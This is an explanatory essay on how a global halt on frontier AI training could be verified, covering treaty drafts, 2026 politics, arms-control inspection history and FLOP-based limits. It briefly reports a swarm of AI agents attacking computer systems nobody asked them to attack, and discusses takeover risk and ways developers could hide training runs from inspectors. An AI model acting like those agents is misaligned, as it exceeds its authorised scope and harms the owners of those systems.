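# Telling Dangerous AI Training from Ordinary Computing under a Global Halt

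## What a global halt would stop and what would keep running

A global halt on frontier AI would be an international agreement that stops AI development beyond a set limit while letting other uses of AI continue. Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026, but several groups have drafted one. Since September, the heads of the largest AI companies have also argued publicly for a slower pace, and the idea has moved from specialist papers into ordinary politics. Any form of halt would be difficult to enforce because the chips that could train a forbidden model also run medical software and weather simulations, often in the same building, and counting chips doesn't show what each one is being used for.

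### The machines and their work

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind modern AI. NVIDIA's H100 is the best-known example. A laptop's main processor can handle many kinds of task quickly, but it does only a few operations at a time. An AI chip does thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks because they need little besides simple arithmetic in enormous amounts.

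A data centre is a building that houses many such chips, along with the power supply, cooling and cabling that let them work together. When somebody asks a chatbot on a phone for a recipe, the phone sends the question to a data centre, perhaps in another country, which does almost all of the computing and sends back the answer.

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, such as multiplying 1.4 kilos of apples by a price of 2.50 a kilo. A job's total FLOP is the amount of work it takes, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The difference matters when drafting a treaty because a slow group of chips running for a year can do as much work as a fast group running for a month.

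Training is computing that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pre-training, a program hides the next word in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real word more likely next time. Repeating this over a vast body of text produces a general model. Any later training is called post-training. One kind is fine-tuning, as when a hospital trains a general model on its old discharge letters so that it writes new ones in the house style. Another is reinforcement learning, as when a developer gives a model thousands of maths problems and reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

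Inference is running a trained model to get outputs, as when a chatbot drafts a letter to a landlord. It doesn't change the model's parameters, however long the conversation. One chip can do all of these jobs in a single day.

### What the drafts would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest text. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI. Scher and colleagues aim to postpone artificial superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand. An automated process adjusts the model's parameters until it performs well,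 and the result is largely opaque even to the people who ran the process. They worry that if a system made this way became capable enough to take control from humanity, there might be no second attempt. Their argument doesn't require this to be probable. They point out that a one-in-ten chance of extinction is already far beyond the risk governments accept from the nuclear industry.

The agreement begins with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. So the two governments would form an Executive Council, offer other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure to join, and pressure those that refused. MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles describes a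 technical body under the council that would track chips, review proposed training runs and update the limits as the technology changed.

States would have to find their existing AI chips, gather the larger groups of them into monitored facilities, and track new ones as they left the factory. Inspectors in the facilities would use chip-use verification, meaning any method that shows what chips are doing, to tell permitted work from forbidden work. The agreement also covers research, because better algorithms let a developer get a more capable model from the same amount of computing, which would gradually weaken a cap on training alone. Export controls would keep chips from states outside the agreement. If a state or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on the facility.

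For the people who run a data centre, the consequences would vary a good deal from job to job.

| Job | Would the MIRI draft allow it? |
|---|---|
| Training a new frontier model | No |
| Training a general model of middling size | Yes, after approval, under monitoring and with methods that inspectors already know |
| Training a small model | Yes, without approval |
| Heavy post-training of an existing model | No, above a separate and lower limit |
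| Running an existing chatbot for the public | Yes, though any large group of chips must be in a monitored facility |
| Training a specialised medical system | Yes, though a large run would need special permission |
| Research into much more efficient training of general models | No, or only under review |

The draft would cap the computing used for training below the amount that went into the leading models of 2025. Companies could therefore keep selling the models they had, but they could not legally train successors of the same size.

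An earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It proposes much the same training limits, chip monitoring and research restrictions. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. It differs mainly in who makes the decisions. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Every member state would have a vote in the agency's general conference, and a fifteen-seat council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority of the council could order a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects, known as a challenge inspection.

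Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council by arguing that authority should follow actual power and that a small body can change the rules quickly. But the council must act unanimously, so either government could in principle block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, their draft commits each country to check on the other independently, using its own intelligence services.

The earlier draft, the If Anyone Builds It text, is also more explicit than the later summary about intent. Proving that a laboratory intends to build superintelligence would be close to impossible, so the draft counts any unauthorised development that breaches the limits as an attempt to build it. The council can, by a two-thirds vote, approve exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety testing, and some of these could exceed the ordinary ceiling on training.

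In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (September 2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a standing system that could temporarily stop training above a set amount of computing. They say much less than the MIRI team about who would decide to use it. They focus on making forbidden training physically difficult, through caps built into the chips, a registry that follows each chip from factory to user, and controls on how many chips manufacturers make and export. They compare the system with taxation, where the tax code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can dodge it, and auditors check the books afterwards. They acknowledge that some of the hardware does not exist in usable form.

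The trigger for the halt is computing rather than tests of a model's dangerous abilities, because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. They also can't be run until the model exists, whereas a regulator can count chips and FLOP before then.

### Why the drafts leave the chips running

If AI chips can build something catastrophic, switching them all off looks safer. It would also be far easier to check, because an inspector would only have to confirm that a data centre was switched off. Scher and colleagues concede much of this objection. As long as the chips exist, a government could break the agreement and attempt a breakout, an open or secret dash to build the forbidden technology before others can stop it, and it might need little time. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give other countries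 years to respond.

They leave the chips running anyway, mainly because inference on existing models has economic value and they doubt that governments would accept a plan that threw it away. They say they tried to balance political viability against effectiveness and may not have found the best balance. The earlier treaty draft gives a similar reason in its preamble, where the parties undertake to preserve access to the benefits of AI while avoiding the dangers. Al Ramiah and colleagues aim their pause at large training runs, so ordinary use of smaller or existing systems falls outside its main trigger, although their possible hardware controls include limits on deploying models.

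Permitting inference makes sense only if existing models are safe enough to run. Scher and colleagues at MIRI write that if developers had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI research, a halt would have to control inference as well, with more invasive measures. They judged their plan technically sufficient for late 2025 and warned that progress would weaken it. Ten months later, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, driven mainly by its growing ability to build its own successors. If he is right, the case for leaving inference alone is weaker now than when Scher and colleagues made it.

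### The politics in December 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that a real pause would require major AI companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). The subject reached a much wider public on Saturday 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published an essay at ten in the morning. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

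They endorsed something well short of a halt. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He asked for time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm that companies had used that time to do so. He cited the acceleration in AI research and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, coordination among democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once and that Altman promised OpenAI would follow. On 29 September the White House issued a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,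 2026) describes as advocating similar steps across the industry. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has pressed for something much closer to a halt, a forced pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

Many people think any slowdown is a mistake. David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, argued that Saturday that a slower America would let adversaries without such scruples catch up. He dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down now, without waiting for government. If they refused, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to their own advantage. President Trump has also pushed back, and his White House does not want to lose its edge over China. Delay also harms people waiting for cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most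 major diseases within a decade. Sceptics have also long asked what anyone would do with the extra time. Amodei thinks that was a fair question in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones, but that researchers can learn enough from today's models to make the time useful.

The objection about rivals is the hardest for a country acting alone to answer. Amodei accepts it, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. The objection has much less force against a halt that also binds China, provided each side can see that the other has stopped.

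Chinese officials responded coldly to the September essay, which called for cooperation but also urged the US government to stop selling powerful chips to China. China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's help in pacing AI while openly seeking to widen America's lead over it. A halt would face a stronger version of this complaint, since it would involve asking China to open its data centres to inspection by a country that restricts its supply of chips.

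The two governments have nonetheless begun to talk about AI, but neither of their two agreements limits model training. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work.

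Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, in an essay that called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced in the essay that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes that passage at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), thinks these steps go in the right direction but not nearly far enough. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. The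 MIRI draft is one of the two deals he suggests. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

On 6 December, less than a week after that exchange, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should stop alone, but that he would back a global, verifiable pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, writes that the pause would have to include China. Amodei put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He considers a global slowdown more realistic. In that scenario, export controls and security measures would hold China back, and the Chinese Communist Party would restrain AI for fear of its effect on the party's rule.

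The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a global system for regulating AI safety and plans to use his country's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement, according to a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from China and the West and published on 24 November, draws on past cooperation between the US and China to explore how far they could verify each other's commitments on AI. The researchers argue that verification could widen what the two governments can agree on, because each would have better grounds for believing that the other was keeping its commitments.

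## Why computing with many legitimate uses may need closer monitoring

Inspectors have monitored missile factories, nuclear plants and chemical works for decades, so the verifiers of a halt could draw on that experience. Whether they would need to monitor data centres more closely than those sites depends on how easily they could tell forbidden from permitted computing, and on how much other information their inspections would reveal.

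The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe examined both questions for modern weapons in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, and every modern arms control agreement limits something with a civilian counterpart. Dual use alone therefore can't explain why states managed to limit long-range missiles but not anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to two properties, which they call distinguishability and integration.

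### Telling uses apart, and what else an inspector sees

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe consider how much the two versions differ in appearance, production and deployment, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour, shipyards build it by a more specialised process, and neither ship can quickly be converted into the other. Many drones are hard to distinguish because they look the same whether a farmer or an army owns them.

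Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industries use a technology. It matters because inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A rival that inspects a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but inspecting a drone factory could reveal the weak points of other drones, how many more the country could build in a war, and trade secrets useful to a foreign competitor.

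If a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to get closer, but if it is also highly integrated, the government has more reason to keep them out. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" and expect arms control to fail there.

### Twenty-nine cases

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 weapons technologies, from torpedoes to cyber weapons, and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They split some technologies into separate periods because the technologies had changed so much, which gave 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both properties, then studied treaties, failed negotiations and declassified intelligence reports to see what states had agreed to and what had prevented agreement.

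| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970: agreements with varied or light monitoring | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery: agreements that states checked with their own intelligence or with limited inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements, and none with verification |

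They judge that 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The most persuasive cases are the technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already find the Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and facilities as the military. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in underground silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still launched from known open sites. The Americans dropped the demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed limits on long-range missiles.

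By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans had no good way to prove that it wasn't a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could pose "an unacceptable risk" of exposing secrets.

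The rest of the evidence is weaker. The same two people rated the technologies and judged the outcomes, already knowing how the negotiations had ended. One of their five dead-zone cases is motor vehicles, and it isn't clear that anyone wanted a treaty on those.

For AI, Vaynman and Volpe predict "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI from the outside, so a verifier would need access to the inner workings of each system. They also expect AI to spread through so many weapons and products that states would refuse that access.

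The prediction extends the theory well beyond its data. Vaynman and Volpe studied complete weapons and left out components such as microprocessors. In an appendix, they give quick ratings to some of the excluded technologies, and rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. But Vaynman and Volpe warn against counting such cases as support for the theory, because states had little to gain from limiting these technologies.

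They also distinguish military from civilian AI systems, whereas a halt would depend on whether somebody is training a large general-purpose model. An army could keep using the models it already had. Training a large model may well be easier to recognise than military software, so the rating for distinguishability could improve. The rating for integration would not improve, because inspectors would enter the same buildings in either case.

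Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should regulate behaviour when they can't regulate the technology. For instance, a treaty might ban certain attacks with AI without restricting the AI systems themselves. They accept that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be tolerable for a cyberattack, but not if the first violation could leave no chance to respond, as the MIRI agreement's drafters fear.

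### The case for closer monitoring, step by step

The argument that AI chips need unusually close monitoring runs as follows:

1. A halt lets most uses of the chips continue.
2. From outside, permitted and forbidden uses look alike.
3. Owning the chips therefore proves nothing, and the verifier has to observe what they are doing.
4. A forbidden training run can be short, so a verifier who visits only occasionally will miss it.

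The opening premise is true by design because the drafts set out to preserve existing services. The tests that Vaynman and Volpe apply to weapons also support the claim that uses look alike. A company can use the same H100, bought from the same factory and installed in the same hall, for a chatbot or a forbidden model, and can switch between them by loading a different program. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may be used for permitted research, commercial products, and military and intelligence work.

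Scher and colleagues at MIRI point out that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors can't detect this difference from satellite images or by counting racks on a visit, but they might detect it with an instrument on the cables.

Knowing how many chips someone owns can sometimes rule out a violation. A laboratory with a handful of chips couldn't complete a large training run in any useful time, so a reliable count would clear it. If a cluster is big enough to train a forbidden model quickly, the count shows only that the owner could break the rules, and the verifier still has to find out whether the owner is doing so.

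Inspectors faced the same problem in Germany after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited arms production, but many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. The firm Rhein-Metall made artillery while claiming to do railway work. The Allies left much of the machinery in place because Germany needed it to pay reparations, so their inspectors had to keep coming back, often unannounced, to check that no factory had been converted to make arms. Germany accepted these inspections because it had lost the war, Vaynman and Volpe note, but neither the United States nor China would be negotiating after a defeat.

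### A forbidden run in three hours

Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100 chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, their draft's limit for training a new model. They assume that the chips work at half their peak speed and use FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits.

A large data centre, by contrast, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little under three hours. On the same assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 100,000 of them perform about 10²⁰ per second and would reach 10²⁴ in about 10,000 seconds.

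| Number of H100s | Time to reach the limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

A developer who broke the halt would probably need longer than these times. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic even for 16 chips, and developers usually lose some efficiency when they spread a training run over many thousands. The developer would also need to have the data, code and experienced staff ready beforehand, and an intelligence service or a whistleblower might notice the preparations.

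The more serious problem is that breaking the rule, which takes three hours, isn't the same as building something dangerous. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. The largest cluster in the table could repeat that training in under nine hours, but the result would be a kind of model that already exists. Superintelligence would presumably take much more computing, unless somebody found a far more efficient method.

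If inspectors made one surprise visit a month, at a random moment, they would arrive during the twelve-day run about 40% of the time and during the three-hour run about once in 250 visits.

Inspectors could miss even a long training run, because developers can pause training. A developer can save a half-trained model, return the chips to ordinary work for the afternoon and resume training in the evening. With a few hours' warning of an inspection, an operator could hide a run that lasts for months. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster, meaning a group of chips large enough to require monitoring, within 12 hours from an international airport. That could leave enough time for a three-hour run to start after the inspectors landed and finish before they reached the cluster.

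Inspectors do not have to watch the chips constantly if tamper-proof equipment keeps a continuous record of the chips' activity. They can read the record a month later and still find the three-hour run. By then, however, the developer may have copied the model and moved it elsewhere. Daley argues that a system which discovers a run at that stage "provides information, not a warning". The recording therefore has to be continuous, but how soon someone must check it depends on how dangerous the finished model might be.

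### Enrichment is dual-use too

Uranium enrichment is an obvious objection, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also produce uranium for a bomb, yet the world has monitored such plants for decades. Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as hard to distinguish on all their tests. An American official they quote wrote in 1967 that other countries could often locate nuclear facilities by their own means, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection", which could also be said of data centres.

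Nuclear inspectors have an advantage, however, because they can account for material much as an auditor accounts for money. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures it in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. A state that diverts that much leaves a gap in its records unless it falsifies them or replaces the missing items with dummies. Inspectors can also seal a container and check months later whether anyone has opened it.

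An inventory won't reveal that a chip was used overnight for a forbidden training run. The chip will still be in its rack in the morning, its serial number will match the register, and any seal on the cabinet will be intact.

This difference helps to explain how the IAEA can cover so much with so few people. In 2024 it made more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 states. In 2023, according to NEI Magazine, its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days on site. That is about eleven days per site, although the average includes both large plants and places that hold very little material. The IAEA regularly sends out a core group of about 275 inspectors, who verified some 27,900 seals in 2021.

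Nuclear inspection already includes continuous monitoring between visits. Scher and colleagues quote an IAEA description of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors around the world. A camera in a storage hall can show that nobody has moved a container of fuel, but a camera in a data centre would show the same rows of cabinets whatever the computers were working on.

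Timing is the other difference. The IAEA publishes estimates of "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The agency uses these estimates to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a diversion.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
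| Pure compounds of either, and other unused material | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either of them inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, including most power-station fuel | 3 to 12 months |

The three-hour run is shorter than these nuclear estimates, but it ends with a model slightly over a legal limit, while the nuclear estimates end with the parts of a working weapon. The twelve-day run is a better comparison, and it takes about as long as converting the most sensitive nuclear materials. Both estimates assume that the cheat has prepared everything else in advance. On timing alone, then, a large AI cluster is more like a store of weapons-grade material than an ordinary power station. But states keep few such stores and don't need them to run a public service, whereas they would need the clusters running every day.

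Inspectors lost access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium after attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In March, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had not seen the stocks for more than eight months, so it could no longer give assurances that Iran had not diverted them. The war then reduced access further. In June, the IAEA (2026) reported to its board that it had stopped all field inspections in February and had since resumed them only at the Bushehr power station.

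If inspectors regain access to the uranium, they can weigh it and find out how much is left. A verifier who lost access to a data centre for eight months could return, count every chip and still not know what they had been used for. The operator's records might help, but only if the verifier could confirm that they were complete.

### Chemicals, missiles and microbes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in the early 1990s, is more encouraging because negotiators agreed to a total ban with intrusive inspections even though chemicals are used almost everywhere. The chemical industry is worth trillions of dollars a year and supplies almost every other industry. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids, and many ordinary plants could quickly switch to making weapons.

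Vaynman and Volpe explain this partly by the minor role of chemical weapons in modern armed forces. Specialised units handled them, so inspectors looking for them would learn little about the rest of the army. The chemical industry's objections also proved manageable, because companies were used to government inspectors, their technology was mature, and the treaty let them cover sensitive equipment during a visit.

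AI companies are in a weaker position on both counts, because their most valuable methods are recent and armed forces are adopting AI for many different purposes. Chemical inspectors can also take a sample and identify it in a laboratory, but there may be nothing comparable to collect once an operator has overwritten a chip's memory.

Missile inspectors came closest to permanent surveillance. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For thirteen years, each side could keep inspectors at the gates of designated factories that had once made such missiles. The inspectors could weigh any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it, but they had no right to enter the factory.

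Inspectors could monitor missile production from the factory gate because a missile is no use until it leaves the factory. A trained model is a file, so it can leave a data centre through a cable, or the company can run it on the chips that trained it. Scher and colleagues think that monitoring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would give some clues. They expect real assurance to require some combination of cameras, monitoring devices on the chips and inspectors inside the building.

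Under the INF Treaty, two great powers accepted foreign inspectors outside important plants for years, which weakens the objection that no great power would. Governments allow their own officials even closer access. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. But a government may still refuse to give a rival's inspectors the same access.

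Biology is the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI is uniquely hard to verify. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, as Daley points out, and laboratories worldwide own the equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which other countries struggled to detect. Negotiators later tried and failed to add inspections. Vaynman and Volpe blame this failure partly on the spread of the equipment and the secrecy of biotechnology companies, and Daley adds that governments quarrelled over biodefence and export controls.

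All four steps of the argument about chips also apply to biology, probably with greater force, yet no monitoring resulted. A technology can need closer inspection than others and still receive less, because governments and companies object to close inspection. Vaynman and Volpe warn that this could happen with AI, and the history of biological weapons lends their warning some support.

The equipment that needs watching is much easier to find in advanced computing than in biology, because large clusters are expensive, use a great deal of electricity and depend on chips from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. No one could compile a comparable list of dangerous fermenters. Finding the machines still doesn't show what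 they are doing, which is the problem the American official described in 1967.

### Changing the rule to suit the inspectors

Negotiators have sometimes changed what a treaty covers because they couldn't tell two activities apart. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides haggled over inspections. Daley recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three a year, while Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year banned other tests but left underground ones legal.

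A halt could copy this solution only in marginal cases, for example by exempting small training runs. Exempting large runs would defeat the halt's purpose.

The rule could also be stricter and forbid the permitted uses. Any activity in a large cluster would then be a violation, so a power meter, a camera and a seal on the switchgear could handle most of the monitoring, and occasional visits might be enough. The argument for close monitoring applies only if the chips are left running.

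Under the MIRI draft, where inspectors can't rule out forbidden work, the operator must switch the chips off, and the inspectors then confirm that they stay off. Scher and colleagues think that until better monitoring technology matures, the choice will probably be between continuous on-site monitoring and keeping the chips off. A state that finds inspection intolerable at one military data centre could therefore shut it down and stay in the agreement, an option Vaynman and Volpe don't consider.

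If a government expelled the inspectors, it could still use idle chips to break out of the halt quickly. Destroying the chips would remove that danger, but it would also end every service they run. The verifier would then have to watch only the chip factories and any clusters the search had missed.

Scher and colleagues prefer keeping the chips partly because they believe inspectors can track them and verify their use. If monitoring proves less reliable than they expect, the case for switching the chips off becomes stronger.

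### How much closer?

Several versions of the comparison are wrong. Biology is harder to verify than AI chips. Chips also wouldn't be the first technology to need continuous monitoring, since inspectors were stationed at missile factories for years and the IAEA's cameras run between visits. And the three-hour run is not a good measure of how fast somebody could build a dangerous system.

If a halt leaves large clusters running, the verifier needs a continuous and trustworthy record of what the chips are doing. Inspectors at most nuclear sites can manage with less because they can return after an absence, measure the material and see whether any is missing. Computing leaves no such stock to measure. The record is needed only for clusters big enough to complete a forbidden run in a useful time, and only if their chips are on. Whether governments would accept this kind of monitoring, and whether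 anyone can yet build the equipment for it, are separate questions.

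## Where the line between dangerous and benign computing is drawn

A complete record of what every chip did would be of little use without a rule for what is forbidden. The draft proposals for a halt forbid training runs that use more than a set number of FLOP. The arithmetic itself is harmless, but the FLOP count serves as a proxy for what the finished model will be able to do, which nobody can measure before the model exists.

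Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit AI abilities directly, and they call computing "an available proxy". Computing is a reasonable proxy because recent progress in AI has come mainly from using more of it in training. Developers also have to decide the size of a large training run in advance, when they reserve the chips and assemble the data, so an inspector can examine the planned size before the run begins.

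A number also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "dangerously capable". In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They wanted to hinder work on larger warheads, and the size of a test explosion was a rough indicator of such work.

### The limits in the MIRI draft

Article IV of the MIRI draft sets different limits for new models and for post-training.

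| Computing used in the run | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and approved methods | Needs approval and approved methods |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and approved methods | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lowest line, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, however the developer describes it. Under the draft, the verifier counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. This keeps developers from discounting operations on less precise numbers, which chips perform faster.

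For a run that needs approval, the government concerned must first give the coalition's technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the FLOP it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the half-finished model and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

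The inspectors also check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, a list of approved model designs, training algorithms and ways of generating training data. This partly makes up for the fact that counting FLOP doesn't capture improvements in algorithms. An unfamiliar method in the code would also be a sign that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

Article IV requires written approval for training runs in the middle band, but its notes describe the band as requiring "reporting but not approval". The article, not the notes, would bind governments. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues again write that these runs must have approval and monitoring.

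The proposal acknowledges that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because that is below the amount used to train several strong models of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason through problems, took about 4 × 10²⁴, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. The gap is meant to allow for better training methods that could produce equally strong models with less computation. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments agreed to keep it.

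### Estimating the size of a job

An inspector can estimate the FLOP in a job from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processes. A token is a word or part of a word. The usual rules of thumb are:

- Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
- Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

When a model processes a token, it multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training starts with the same step, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to work out how to change the parameters and two to pass the error back to the previous layer. These counts leave out some smaller amounts of work, such as the extra operations needed to relate each token to earlier ones in a long document.

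DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, has 671 billion parameters in total. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Only these active parameters go into the estimate. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That agrees with the figure of about 3 × 10²⁴ that the MIRI team gives.

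Running the finished model takes 2 × 37 billion, or 74 billion, FLOP per token, so processing about 13.5 trillion tokens would take 10²⁴ FLOP. A chatbot with 100 million daily users, averaging 5,000 tokens each per day, would process that many in 27 days. It could do so every month without breaking the halt, because its parameters would never change.

A meter that counted only total FLOP would therefore give the same reading for a popular chatbot and a forbidden training run.

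### Hard cases

A climate simulation on AI chips is easy to classify once the verifier knows what it is. The program uses physical equations to calculate how air and water move and doesn't train a model, so the limits don't apply however long it runs. But some newer forecasting programs are neural networks that learn from past weather records. Training one changes its parameters, so that training counts toward the limits.

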